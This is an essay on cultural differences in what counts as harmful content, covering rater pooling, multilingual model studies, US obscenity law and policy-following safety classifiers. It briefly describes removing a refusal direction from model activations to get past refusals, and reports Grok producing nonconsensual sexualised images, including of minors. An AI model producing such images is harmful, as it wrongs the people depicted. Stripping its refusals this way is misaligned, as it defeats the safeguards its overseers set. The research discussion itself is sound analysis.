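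Culture improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers accounted for demographics. The exceptions were the dataset by Rastogi and colleagues and another whose raters were nearly all in a single zone. On average, culture explained about 5% of the remaining variation in how strict raters were. It explained 18.5% in a dataset about stereotypes in pictures, but only about 1% in one about chatbot conversations.

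These percentages may understate cultural differences, because the added term measures only whether one culture is stricter than another overall. Suppose people in one country object to blasphemy and people in another object equally often to alcohol. The two countries' average ratings would be the same and the term would be zero, even though they disagree about nearly every item about either subject.

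Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual items. They divided the map into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. For example, all five raters from one quadrant considered a comment telling the Catholic Church to "wise up" harmful, but none of the eight raters from another did. In the four datasets with the most usable items, 10.9% to 13.9% of items met the definition. A stricter cutoff reduced the overall rate to about 3%.

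Some of the 10% is probably noise, since the method accepts groups of as few as three raters. Suppose that everyone, whatever their culture, has a 30% chance of objecting to an item. The method would still label the item culturally sensitive about 17% of the time with three raters from each of two quadrants, and about 8% of the time with fifteen from each. The regressions are therefore better evidence that cultures differ, and the item counts only roughly indicate how often the difference would change a verdict.

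### How pooling hides a minority

Even a large and real difference can disappear when a developer combines everyone's votes. Suppose one group supplies 70% of the raters and another supplies 30%. An item offends 20% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one. The share of all raters who object is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38

A majority rule therefore passes an item that four fifths of the smaller group consider harmful. At these rates of objection, the smaller group would have to make up more than half of the raters to change the result.

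Projects often use only three to five raters per item, which also adds noise. The table shows how often at least three of five randomly chosen raters would object.

| Where the five raters come from | Share who object | Chance that the panel flags the item |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 20% | 6% |
| Smaller group | 80% | 94% |
| Both groups, in proportion | 38% | 28% |

Hiring more raters removes the noise but makes the other problem worse. A panel of 500 from the combined pool would almost never flag the item, so the smaller group would lose even the 28% chance of a flag that it had with a small panel.

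The pooled figure of 38% also doesn't show whether the two groups differ, since it would be the same if every rater in both groups had a 38% chance of objecting. Lowering the threshold to 35% would catch items that divide the groups this way, but also every item that both groups object to at the same 38% rate. A developer who records votes by group can tell these cases apart, though this doesn't settle whose objections should count.

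If the developer keeps only the majority label, the item enters the training data as harmless, and no test against the same labels will reveal a problem.

Existing safety checks seem to miss harms that a broader pool of raters notices. Rastogi and colleagues compared such a pool with trained policy raters and two image classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The policy raters and both classifiers often passed pictures in the "bias" category that the broader pool considered harmful. Nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether they missed these harms because of those backgrounds or because they were following a policy to look for something else.

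### Moral directions in several languages

Models also learn from text in many languages, so they might pick up cultural differences that the labels leave out. Researchers first tested this with the "moral direction", a line through a model's embeddings that runs from actions people condemn to actions they approve of.

The method starts with a list of verbs, some for good actions and some for bad ones. Researchers insert each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and average the ten embeddings. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the averages differ most. Because the questions are identical apart from the verb, the largest difference should be whether the action is good or bad. A new sentence with embedding e gets the score

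s = (e − ē) · w / c

where ē is the average embedding, w is the direction and c scales the verbs' scores to between −1 (bad) and 1 (good). The researchers don't have to label the verbs to find the direction, but they do have to check that it tracks approval and not some other large difference.

In *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) applied the method to XLM-R, a multilingual model, in English, Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. The scores in any two languages correlated at 0.92 or higher. The developers of this version of XLM-R had trained it to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The researchers pointed out that this training alone could have produced the agreement, so the correlations may not reflect shared morality.

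In a fuller study, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), the same team trained versions without explicitly matched translations. The correlations between languages in the multilingual model now ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. The scores also agreed fairly well with people's ratings of the same actions in every language, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.86.

Many of the remaining differences between languages were mistakes rather than cultural differences. The multilingual model scored the English "Pure poison" at −0.69 and the German "Pures Gift", which means the same, at 0.65, probably because it confused the German word with the English "gift". It also scored a threat to strangle someone at 0.90 in German.

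The researchers then compared the models with people in the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic and China, using published answers to a questionnaire about moral values. No model reproduced any country's pattern of average answers, and the differences between languages in the models didn't match the differences between peoples. In the three Western countries, individuals and political camps seemed to differ more than the national averages did.

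These models are small and old, and many of the people surveyed were students, so we can't infer much about current systems from the numbers. But the study identified a mistake that is still easy to make. A model can agree well with people's average judgement in every language, and give different scores in different languages, without following any real differences between the speakers.

### Changing the language changes the verdict

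Larger models have the same problem, according to *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which the researchers have since revised with newer models. They asked 13 open models, in six languages, whether actions were morally permissible. One of their four datasets, UniMoral, contains judgements that people made in each language, so a model that adapted to local norms could do well in all six.

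The models' average F1 score was 75 in English, 63 in Spanish, 62 in Chinese, 57 in Russian, 47 in Arabic and 32 in Hindi. On another collection, which Chinese annotators labeled, the models' verdicts matched the labels best when the questions were in Russian. So changing the language changed the models' verdicts but did not reliably bring them closer to the verdicts of people who speak that language.

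This doesn't show that the models applied English-speaking morality to Hindi dilemmas, because they may understand Hindi less well. People may also have agreed less with one another in some languages, which would lower the best score a model could get.

Farid and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the explanations given by one model, Qwen 3.5 27B. These focused mostly on consequences in five of the six languages, but put more weight on duty in Hindi. On UniMoral, the researchers also checked whether people's moral values predicted the models' choices. Concern for care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

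The finding about explanations depends on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which classified the reasoning. Llama may describe unfamiliar moral arguments in the Western philosophical terms common in its training data. An expert checked 40 of its classifications and mostly agreed, but all 40 were in English or Hindi. The similarity between the other four languages could therefore partly come from how Llama classified them.

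### When the judge may be at fault

This problem is more serious in *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026). The researchers translated and adapted 12,584 prompts and responses from BeaverTails into Urdu, then scored both versions with Beaver-Dam-7B, a classifier trained mainly on English. It flagged 74.12% of the English responses and 88.74% of the Urdu ones. The researchers conclude that safeguards fail on risks specific to Pakistan, such as sectarian conflict.

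However, this test used translations of existing responses, not new answers that a model wrote in Urdu, and 84% of the examples needed no cultural changes. A higher flag rate for nearly the same content suggests that the classifier treats Urdu differently. The rate was even higher, 93.06%, for raw machine translations, so awkward Urdu may raise the score regardless of what the text means.

The classifier's errors could explain the whole result. The researchers defend it on the grounds that it agreed with people on 88% of a sample of Urdu texts and 92% of the matching English ones. If the 8% of errors in English were all missed harms and the 12% in Urdu were all false alarms, the flag rate would rise by 20 points from English to Urdu even if the content were equally harmful, which is more than the observed rise of 14.6 points.

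### Not knowing a norm

Human labels avoid this difficulty. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write or check test cases in seven Southeast Asian languages, each with an English version. Some prompts mention a local festival or public figure but have an obvious intent. Others come from lists of things not to do in each country and ask for content that encourages them, so detecting the harm requires knowledge of the local norm.

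The researchers measured how well safeguard models ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, on a scale up to 100. The average score was about 5 or 6 points lower in the local language than in English. Even in English, it was about 36 points lower for prompts that required knowledge of norms than for prompts with an obvious intent. Translating prompts into English before checking them would therefore fix only the smaller drop, the one caused by language.

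Part of the 36-point drop comes from the measure. A detector that guesses gets a score roughly equal to the percentage of prompts that are harmful. About half of the prompts with an obvious intent were harmful, but the percentage was probably lower for the others, because the researchers counted many disputed prompts as safe.

Four local people labelled each request for forbidden content, and the researchers used the label "sensitive" when there was no clear majority. For example, some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, while others considered it unsafe. The three safeguard models that the researchers examined usually scored sensitive requests as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so a developer couldn't use the scores to find the borderline cases.

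Tasawong and colleagues also told three general models to consider the norms of the relevant country. This raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points on prompts in the local languages. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 2.7. The most likely explanation is that the instruction helps only models that have learned the local norms.

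### Knowing a norm and not applying it

In China, giving a man a green hat suggests that his wife is unfaithful, whereas in Saudi Arabia green has good associations. A model may have learned this and still help a user choose a green hat for a Chinese colleague.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested this with about 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some of their questions ask directly whether an act is acceptable. "Trap" questions make an ordinary request that would break a taboo if fulfilled, without mentioning the taboo. The table shows the English results for two models, both now old.

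| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the taboo and respected it | 27.2% | 28.9% |
| Knew the taboo but broke it | 68.2% | 63.2% |
| Did not know the taboo and broke it | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| Did not know the taboo but gave a safe answer | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Across English, Chinese and Spanish, the share of taboos that a model knew but broke ranged from 48.5% to 75.9%. If these figures are right, teaching the models more taboos would prevent few of the violations.

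The study probably overestimates what the models knew, though. The table lists GPT-4o-mini as knowing about 95% of the taboos, but the model answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly, so the standard for knowing a taboo was apparently lenient. A cautious model can also do well on direct questions by tending to answer "no". When the researchers changed the questions so that the act was acceptable, GPT-4o-mini still objected 19.7% of the time.

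GPT-4o extracted the taboos from websites, wrote the trap questions and judged the answers. People checked each stage, and its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators. But a taboo that GPT-4o missed in the source text never entered the test, and an answer counted as safe if GPT-4o missed the violation. The real violation rate could therefore be higher for obscure taboos.

Several models broke a culture's taboos more often when that culture was close to the one associated with the question's language. An English question about a distant country may make a model more careful than one about a familiar country. This would fit the idea that models often have the relevant knowledge but need a cue to use it.

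Training can have some of the same effect as the cue. He et al. trained Qwen3 8B on new trap questions with culturally appropriate answers and on questions based on the World Values Survey. The share of taboos that the model both knew and respected in English rose from 28.9% to 75.3%. Training on the trap questions alone also reduced violations sharply, but it lowered the model's accuracy on direct questions from 75.6% to 69.0%. The researchers attribute this to the model reacting to sensitive words and ignoring the cultural context.

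### Knowledge that refusal hides

A model may also fail to express a norm because safety training has taught it to refuse the question. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested 26 models on survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 864 questions, 29 were on topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence.

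When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it had given to the possible answers just before it began to write. They rescaled these to add up to 1, calculated the average answer ŷ and compared it with the average y in the survey:

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest answer − lowest answer)

If people average 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model's average is 2.6, the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8.

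On the 29 sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 on average and the open answers scored 0.690, a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The two averages also cover different cases, because models refused some questions more than others. When the researchers rated a wider set of 222 questions as sensitive, the difference did not hold for the added questions. The evidence that hidden answers are better than open ones is therefore weak, but they were at least about as accurate, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

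Steering provides better evidence that refusal is separate. Removing a refusal direction from a model's activations led the model to give the answer it already favoured. This fits the earlier finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

Zahraei and colleagues classified 11 of the 29 questions as cases of suppression, where models often refused but were fairly accurate when they answered. In another nine, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but got people's views wrong. Asking what an average person from the country would say helped with the first group, but it can't help with the second, because the models have no better answer to give. Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish made the answers less accurate on average.

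A model that can report what most people in a country think would be useful to a researcher or a traveller, but that doesn't mean a moderation system should define harm by those views, especially when the question is whether a husband may beat his wife. A national average also has the same problem as the pooled raters, on a larger scale, because a country's majority can outvote the people a rule is supposed to protect.

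## Which community decides what is obscene?

American courts were already arguing in the 1950s about whose reaction to sexual material should count. The stakes are higher than in moderation, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene material and a state can imprison someone for selling it. (Most pornography is not obscene in this legal sense.) But like a developer who serves many communities, judges had to choose whether to apply one standard to everyone or let the standard vary from place to place.

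A jury convicted Samuel Roth, a New York bookseller, of mailing an obscene book and obscene advertisements. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Roth v. United States* (1957) and rejected the test from an English case, *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), which let courts condemn a book for the effect that isolated passages might have on the most susceptible readers. Under *Roth*, jurors instead had to decide whether the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work's dominant theme appealed to "prurient interest", meaning roughly a lustful interest in sex.

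The judge at Roth's trial told the jurors that they alone could decide what the community's "common conscience" was. He told them to include young and old, religious and irreligious, but the instructions that the Supreme Court quoted don't specify where the community was. Kendra Albert's *Imagine a Community* (2023) describes the confusion that followed. Some courts took the community to be the whole nation, and others a smaller area. Some commentators thought it referred to time, so jurors should apply the standards of their own day. Thirteen Supreme Court obscenity cases between 1957 and 1968 produced 54 separate opinions, and from 1967 the justices often reversed convictions without explaining why.

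### What the jury decides

The next test came from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. California* (1973). A man named Miller had mailed unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. A majority of five justices agreed on a three-part test, under which material is obscene only if it meets all three parts.

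| Part of the test | Question for the jury | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prurient interest | Does the work as a whole appeal to a prurient interest in sex? | The community's |
| Patent offensiveness | Does it show or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way? | The community's, but state law has to define the conduct |
| Serious value | Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value? | A reasonable person's, since 1987 |

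Chief Justice Burger wrote that the nation was "simply too big and too diverse" for a single standard of offensiveness. He argued that people in Maine or Mississippi should not have to accept what people tolerate in Las Vegas or New York. Yet the Court approved of the jurors in Miller's trial applying the standards of California, which had about 20 million people at the time. California may also have been too diverse to have a single standard.

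In *Hamling v. United States*, a year later, the Court decided that a judge doesn't have to tell jurors exactly which area's standards to apply. Prosecutors don't need expert evidence about local opinion either, because jurors can rely on what they know of their neighbours. Albert argues that the justices chose a local community because they couldn't imagine a national one, then left the local one undefined. Albert also argues that talk of "community" let courts avoid admitting that the state was preferring some speakers and messages to others.

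Albert's best evidence concerns sexual minorities. In 1985, the Court distinguished a prurient interest from "normal, healthy sexual desires", which makes it easy for jurors to treat unusual desires as obscene. Into the 1990s, state courts ruled that material showing two men was obscene when similar material showing a man and a woman would probably not have caused a scandal. The average-person standard doesn't prevent this, for the same reason that pooling raters' votes can hide what offends a smaller group.

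### Why the community does not decide value

In 1983, detectives in Rockford, Illinois, bought magazines from attendants at two adult bookstores. At the attendants' trials, the judges told jurors to decide whether the magazines were obscene, including whether they had any value, by asking how ordinary adults in Illinois would view them. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this instruction was unconstitutional. It sent the cases back to a lower court to decide whether the mistake could have affected the verdicts.

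The First Amendment protects ideas that most people reject, so the majority reasoned that a work's value can't depend on how many local people accept it. Otherwise, selling a satirical novel could be legal in one town and a crime in the next. Jurors must ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, even if most people would not. Justice Blackmun added that a majority of the public may not dictate to art critics, literary scholars or scientists what value they can find in a work.

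A community has authority over what offends it but not over what is worth reading. This makes sense because its members can hardly be mistaken about what offends them, but they may well fail to see that a novel is good.

Justice Scalia agreed that this was what *Miller* meant but doubted that anyone could apply it. He thought artistic value couldn't be assessed objectively, since accomplished people have found art in the copy of a soup can. Asking whether a reasonable person *could* find value would be no better, because the answer would always be yes. The result therefore depends heavily on how generously jurors read "reasonable". Very little is obscene if one respected critic is enough to save a work, but if jurors assume that most people are reasonable, the majority's view again decides whether a work has value, which *Pope* ruled out.

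### Other countries use different criteria

English law also moved away from *Hicklin*, but not towards community standards. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, an article is obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. Jurors therefore have to consider who the likely audience is and how the material would affect them. Material that only disgusts its readers doesn't meet this test, however offensive the local community finds it. The Act also provides a defence if publication is for the public good because it serves science, literature, art or learning. Both sides can call experts on this point.

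Canada's Criminal Code defines a publication as obscene if a dominant characteristic is the "undue exploitation of sex", alone or combined with crime, horror, cruelty or violence. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should decide what is "undue" by asking what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing, based on how much harm might follow, such as men mistreating women. Explicit sex combined with violence is almost always undue. Explicit sex that is neither violent nor degrading is generally acceptable unless its makers used children.

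Two invented films show that American and Canadian obscenity laws differ in more than strictness. The first contains explicit but affectionate sex, has no artistic value, and appals the people of a small American town. The second combines explicit sex with violence, and the same town tolerates it. Jurors there could find only the first film obscene, whereas a Canadian court would probably find only the second obscene. The two rules rank the films in opposite order, so a developer couldn't turn one rule into the other by moving a threshold. The Stable Diffusion filter did not check for violence, so it could not have applied the Canadian rule at any setting.

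### One website, many communities

Local standards were easier to defend when sellers used the mail, because they could avoid sending a magazine to a strict town. Even then, Justice Brennan warned in *Hamling* that national distributors would censor themselves, since they couldn't know every town's standard and wouldn't want to fight a prosecution far from home.

The difficulty is easy to see with numbers. Suppose three communities tolerate material up to levels 9, 6 and 3 on a ten-point scale of explicitness. A seller can mail a magazine at level 5 to the first two and skip the third. A website at level 5 reaches all three, so its owner risks prosecution in the strictest one. If the owner can't choose the audience, the safe limit is

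limit = min(9, 6, 3) = 3

A national standard set at the average, 6, would allow the website. But it would expose the third community to material it rejects, and deny the first community anything between 6 and 9. The majority in *Miller* used the second problem to argue that a national standard could suppress as much speech as local ones. That argument works for the mail, but it fails if every local standard applies to every website, because the first community then loses everything above 3.

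The Supreme Court has never settled which community decides what is obscene. In 1989, it told a company that sold recorded sexual messages by telephone to find its own way to comply with different local standards, for example by screening calls from outside an area. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), the justices held that relying on community standards did not by itself make an internet law unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why. Justice O'Connor favoured a national standard for the internet because website owners couldn't control where their audience was.

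Two appeals courts then drew opposite conclusions. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the western United States, decided in a case about spam emails that online obscenity should be judged by a national standard. In 2010, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the use of central Florida's standards against a pornographer who sold online. Albert thinks the Ninth Circuit probably misread *Ashcroft*. Neither case reached the Supreme Court, and federal prosecutors soon largely stopped prosecuting adult pornography. States continued to prosecute it, but mostly when local businesses sold it, because the relevant community was clearer in those cases.

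### Rules without a community

Private companies filled the gap. Payment companies have long told pornography sites what they may sell, down to lists of forbidden words, and many sites ban hypnosis or any appearance of drunkenness. Albert points out that Mastercard borrows from *Miller* in a rule against selling an image that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". But the rule doesn't refer to any community or local law, and it leaves out literary, political and scientific value.

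In *Postmodern Community Standards*, a May 2024 review of Albert's essay, James Grimmelmann points out the irony that platforms and payment companies have created national and sometimes international standards after judges spent decades avoiding a national one. Facebook even called its rules "community standards" when it first published them in 2009. Grimmelmann objects that companies apply such rules without real regard for what actual communities think.

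A platform can add restrictions for a strict community but can't easily remove the ones its payment company imposes, so local rules can vary only by being stricter, as Albert notes. Payment companies are understandably cautious because they risk lawsuits and damage to their brands, but those risks are not evidence of what anyone finds obscene.

### A jury and a classifier

Today's classifiers should be compared with real juries, which have serious faults too. The two differ most in whom they represent. Jurors come from the area of the trial, while a classifier's annotators may live nowhere near the people affected. In a federal criminal case, all twelve jurors also have to agree before they can convict. Suppose 80% of a community finds a magazine patently offensive. If jurors simply voted their own reactions, twelve random residents would all object only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The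 earlier panel of five raters, deciding by majority, would label it offensive 94% of the time. Real jurors deliberate and try to judge as the average person would, so the 7% doesn't predict how often they would agree. But requiring unanimity gives a tolerant minority some power to protect speech, which it doesn't have when the majority decides the label.

Jurors explain their decisions no better than a classifier does. They return a verdict of guilty or not guilty and, as Grimmelmann emphasises, never state the community standard they applied. A later publisher can learn that one magazine was obscene without learning what made it so. A classifier at least provides a score. Outsiders with access to it can also change one detail of a picture and run it again, as the Guardian journalist did with the bra, whereas nobody can rerun a trial with one detail changed. A language model can also write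 an explanation, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

The legal test clearly handles context and value better than a single score does. Jurors must consider the whole work, and serious value protects it no matter how offensive it is. The Court in *Miller* gave the example of medical books, which often need graphic pictures of anatomy. A classifier given one photograph from such a book may be unable to recognise the photograph's purpose.

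A total score can't reproduce the legal test, even if the classifier measures value correctly. Suppose it rates prurience, offensiveness and value from 0 to 1, and a work has each quality if it scores at least 0.5. A novel scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so its value protects it. A magazine scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so it is obscene. If the system adds the first two scores and subtracts the third, the novel totals 1.2 and the magazine 1.1. Any threshold that catches the magazine also catches the novel, so the developer would have to check the three scores separately, as the legal test does.

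Courts also offer better appeals than platforms do. A defendant can ask a higher court to review the constitutional questions independently, and the judges can look at the material themselves. A platform user can appeal only if the company allows it, and Meta's Oversight Board hears very few cases. A company may reasonably offer less than a court, since removing a post is less serious than sending someone to prison and no court could hear billions of cases. The company's first decision can therefore be quick, but users should still have a way to challenge it.

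A classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, while the Supreme Court accepts that different juries may reach different conclusions about the same material. The classifier's consistency is fairer if juries differ at random, but if they differ because their communities do, using a single classifier imposes the uniformity that the Court rejected in *Miller*.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

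In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

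OpenAI's stated principle was to treat adults like adults. The company still had to decide what content to allow them, even though the principle seems to replace the question of community standards with one about age. The heise online article *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* notes that Altman didn't specify how far "erotica" would go.

The launch of OpenAI's adult mode moved from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. By March it had no date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT would write sexual text but would not produce explicit pictures, audio or video, as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarises. A spokesperson described the text as "smut" rather than pornography.

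OpenAI draws its line by medium, regardless of how explicit or offensive the content is. American obscenity law doesn't make that distinction, since *Miller* covers works that "depict or describe" sexual conduct and Roth was convicted partly over a book. But OpenAI's line is much easier to apply, because software can tell text from a picture without any concept of prurience.

The main objections to adult mode were also mostly about its effects on users rather than its offensiveness. OpenAI's eight outside advisers on wellbeing reportedly all warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to use it. Concern about the likely audience is closer to the English test than to the American one. At one point, the company's age-prediction system classified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that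 error rate could let in about 12 million of them. Treating adults like adults therefore also depends on where the company sets the classifier's threshold.

In late March 2026, OpenAI put its planned adult mode on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first, according to Android Authority. Investors and staff had also raised concerns. In August, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT with tighter limits on explicit content for users it identifies as 13 to 17 (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). In September, adult mode still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotica still applied to adults, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

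No community in the *Miller* sense made this decision. Staff, advisers and investors influenced it, for reasons that included business priorities and legal risk. Users who disagree can switch to another chatbot, such as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has a highly sexualised companion character (Fortune, 2025). Competition between chatbots may therefore preserve some of the variety that payment companies have removed from pornography sites. But it lets only customers choose a standard, and other people affected by the material have no say.

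### Images made without consent

Grok was also at the centre of a scandal about consent, which is a different issue from obscenity. Users flooded the social network X with images in which Grok had "undressed" people, including some minors, and the controversy led to bans in some regions, TechSpot reports. xAI issued a safety patch, but users could still create sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

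Community standards are the wrong tool for judging these images. If someone takes a woman's holiday photograph and has Grok put her in underwear, the result might offend nobody on a beach and would almost certainly not be obscene under *Miller*. It still wrongs her, because she didn't agree to it. An explicit film could be obscene in a strict town even though every actor in it consented. Greater public tolerance of nudity would make the film less likely to be obscene, but it would do nothing to excuse the picture of the woman. (Sexual images of children need separate rules again, because a child can't consent to them.)

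Axios reports that the Grok images alarmed OpenAI's investors. The investors had some reason to worry about whether a company's safeguards would hold. But the images were wrong because the people in them hadn't consented, and a private text conversation between an adult and a chatbot doesn't have to involve any real person's likeness. Lack of consent is therefore a weak argument against erotic text about invented characters.

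If two pictures are identical but the subject gave permission for only one, no classifier, however good, could tell which one from the pictures alone. A developer could block all sexualised edits of photographs of real people, but this would also stop adults from editing pictures of themselves. To allow some of these edits, the developer would need information from outside the picture, such as proof of permission from the person it shows.

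## Can written rules or several communities' judgements replace the model's category?

An American obscenity trial combines a written law with a jury's judgement. Developers who want people, rather than a model's internal categories, to define harm have tried versions of both. They can give a model a written policy each time it classifies something, or record how different people judge the same cases and choose whose judgement to apply.

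### Giving the model the policy

An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples, so a developer who changes the policy has to label new examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that avoid this. The developer gives the model the policy along with the content, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. A video game forum could ban posts about cheating and later allow them by editing one sentence of its policy.

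The models follow the design of an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements under a policy. Developers can write their own policies or, for teenage users, use the ready-made ones offered in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models had to classify each text correctly under every one of several policies. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With five policies per text, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its errors were independent.

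Detailed policies seem to help. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only Bluesky's short label descriptions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate. With the full policy, the best model had an F1 score of 60 on 1,000 random posts, against 22 for Bluesky's own system. Only 27 of the posts were unsafe, so both scores are imprecise, but the gap is large.

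### Do verdicts follow the definition?

A model could read a policy and still mostly apply its own idea of harm. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested this in *To Jev or Not?* with HATEDECIDE, an evaluation on four datasets that define hate speech differently. Dynamic's definition excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another dataset's definition covers hostility based on any innate characteristic.

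Seven models classified the same texts from four datasets with and without each dataset's definition. Six were configurations of "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers, and the seventh was CoPE, a model trained to apply whatever policy it receives. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the definition significantly improved agreement with the human labels in 8, worsened it in 8 and had no clear effect in 12. CoPE agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

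The definitions changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' verdicts, but often from right to wrong. For one small Qwen model on Dynamic, the definition corrected 7% of the verdicts and made 14% wrong.

Agreement with labels is an imperfect test, because annotators don't always follow the definition either. The researchers also had to borrow a definition for one dataset. They paired each text with only one definition, so they couldn't check whether a verdict changed when a different definition required it.

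In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a more direct test. They took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the model now called the texts safe. Qwen3 4B did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard 8B, which was built to follow supplied policies, did so 36% of the time. Some texts may also have broken another rule, but that can't explain the gap between the models. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%.

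Reasoning helps with images too, but it is slow. Song and colleagues measured how well one Qwen model changed its verdicts when the policy changed. Reasoning raised its score from 18.6 to 29.8 out of 100, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13. Current models thus follow a supplied policy to some extent, but a developer can't assume that adding a sentence to it will have the intended effect.

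### Splitting the definition into questions

Developers can also break a definition into parts, as Girón and colleagues do with their ten-question checklist, xList-Hate. Its questions cover hostility, protected groups, slurs, calls for violence, and whether the writer endorses the hateful message or only quotes it. The language model answers each question in a separate run, without seeing its other answers, and is never asked whether the text is hate speech.

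The researchers use labelled data to train the decision tree that combines the answers, because datasets differ in which combinations count as hateful, and a fixed rule would impose one definition on all of them. Even on datasets the tree had not seen, the checklist usually beat asking the model directly. With Gemma 3 27B, it ranked a hateful post from the HateXplain dataset above a harmless one 80.2% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the direct question. But the comparison favoured the checklist, because its prompts included examples and its tree was trained on labels, while the direct method used neither examples nor labels.

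Paschalides and colleagues gave both methods the same definition and used fixed rules to combine the answers. In 30 comparisons on three datasets, splitting the definition helped in 6 and hurt in 11. The rules usually required a "yes" to every question, so one wrong "no" could cause a hateful text to be missed. With the definition split, one model caught 17% of the hateful HateCheck sentences, down from 76%.

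The main objection to both written policies and checklists is that the model still has to interpret every word. A policy may forbid "dehumanising" language, but the model still uses its own categories to determine whether comparing immigrants to a flood is dehumanising. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which two models used the same policy to classify the same obscene insult about Christ. Gemma treated it as an attack on Christians and labelled it "intolerance", while Qwen labelled it "rude" for its crude language. A further rule could settle this case, but its words would also need interpreting, which is the problem Kripke's sceptic raised.

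Defenders can reply that small questions are easier to check and correct. When a model called Laya answered separate questions about the texts in Dynamic, the share of hateful texts it caught fell from 55% to 28%. The most common reason was that it judged the abuse unintentional. A developer who sees this can rewrite the question about intent, but couldn't tell what to fix from a single low score.

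The reply works better for some questions than for others. All six decision models had F1 scores above 92 at identifying the group mentioned in a HateCheck sentence, but none scored above 54 at naming the kind of abuse in the Dynamic dataset. Girón and colleagues' last question, whether a reasonable member of the target group would feel attacked, is probably as disputed as "hateful". The model's written reasons can also mislead a reviewer. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy. I agree with the objection that interpretation never ends, but I think smaller questions still let people settle some of the disagreement by rereading the text.

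### Choosing a jury

Clearer rules don't help much when people understand the rule and the case equally well and still disagree. Developers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote before training. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment.

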